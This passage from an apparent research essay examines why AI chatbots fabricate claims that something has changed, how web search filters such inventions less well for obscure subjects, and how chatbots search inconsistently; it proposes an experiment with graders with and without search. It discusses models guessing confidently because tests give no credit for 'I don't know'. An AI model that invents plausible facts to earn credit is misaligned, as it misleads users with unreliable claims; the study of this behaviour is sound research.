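For the capture of a president, r might be 99%, so a search that finds nothing leaves a probability of about 1% that it happened. For a vote in a small town whose minutes are not online, r might be 40%, which leaves about 38%. Search should therefore remove most invented changes about famous people and large institutions, but fewer about obscure people and small institutions.

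Search also makes standing claims easier to check, sometimes more than it does claims of change. If Marlow Bay's website lists charging hours of 8 am to 8 pm, it contradicts the claim that the meters run until 6 pm. It does not clearly contradict the claim that the council changed the hours in March, unless the page has a later date, because the council may not have updated the page. In small towns, search could thus widen the difference between the two forms.

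Chatbots do not always search when they should. Two days after the attack on Caracas, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT *Wired*'s question again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) notes that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, and concludes that the decision to search was inconsistent. Searching takes time and computing power, so automated systems decide which questions need it. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which could have led it to use fewer resources on the answer. The denials may therefore be better evidence of how models answer without searching than of how they weigh news of a change.

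Letting a chatbot search does not remove its incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025) observe that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Searches will fail in this way most often on small, local and very recent matters, where an invented change is also hardest to refute.

Researchers could test the selection argument inexpensively by having a model write 20 supports for each of several hundred claims, half true and half false, and giving all the supports to two graders, one with web search and one without. Checkers and coders would then work separately, as in the general count proposed earlier. If the argument is right, the share of supports that report a change should be higher among those the grader without search accepts than among all the supports written, and this increase should be larger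 for fabricated supports than for true ones. With search, the increase should shrink for prominent subjects but persist for obscure ones. To see whether training has the same effect, researchers could compare versions of an open model saved before and after its training on human preferences, using the same claims and worked examples in each prompt.
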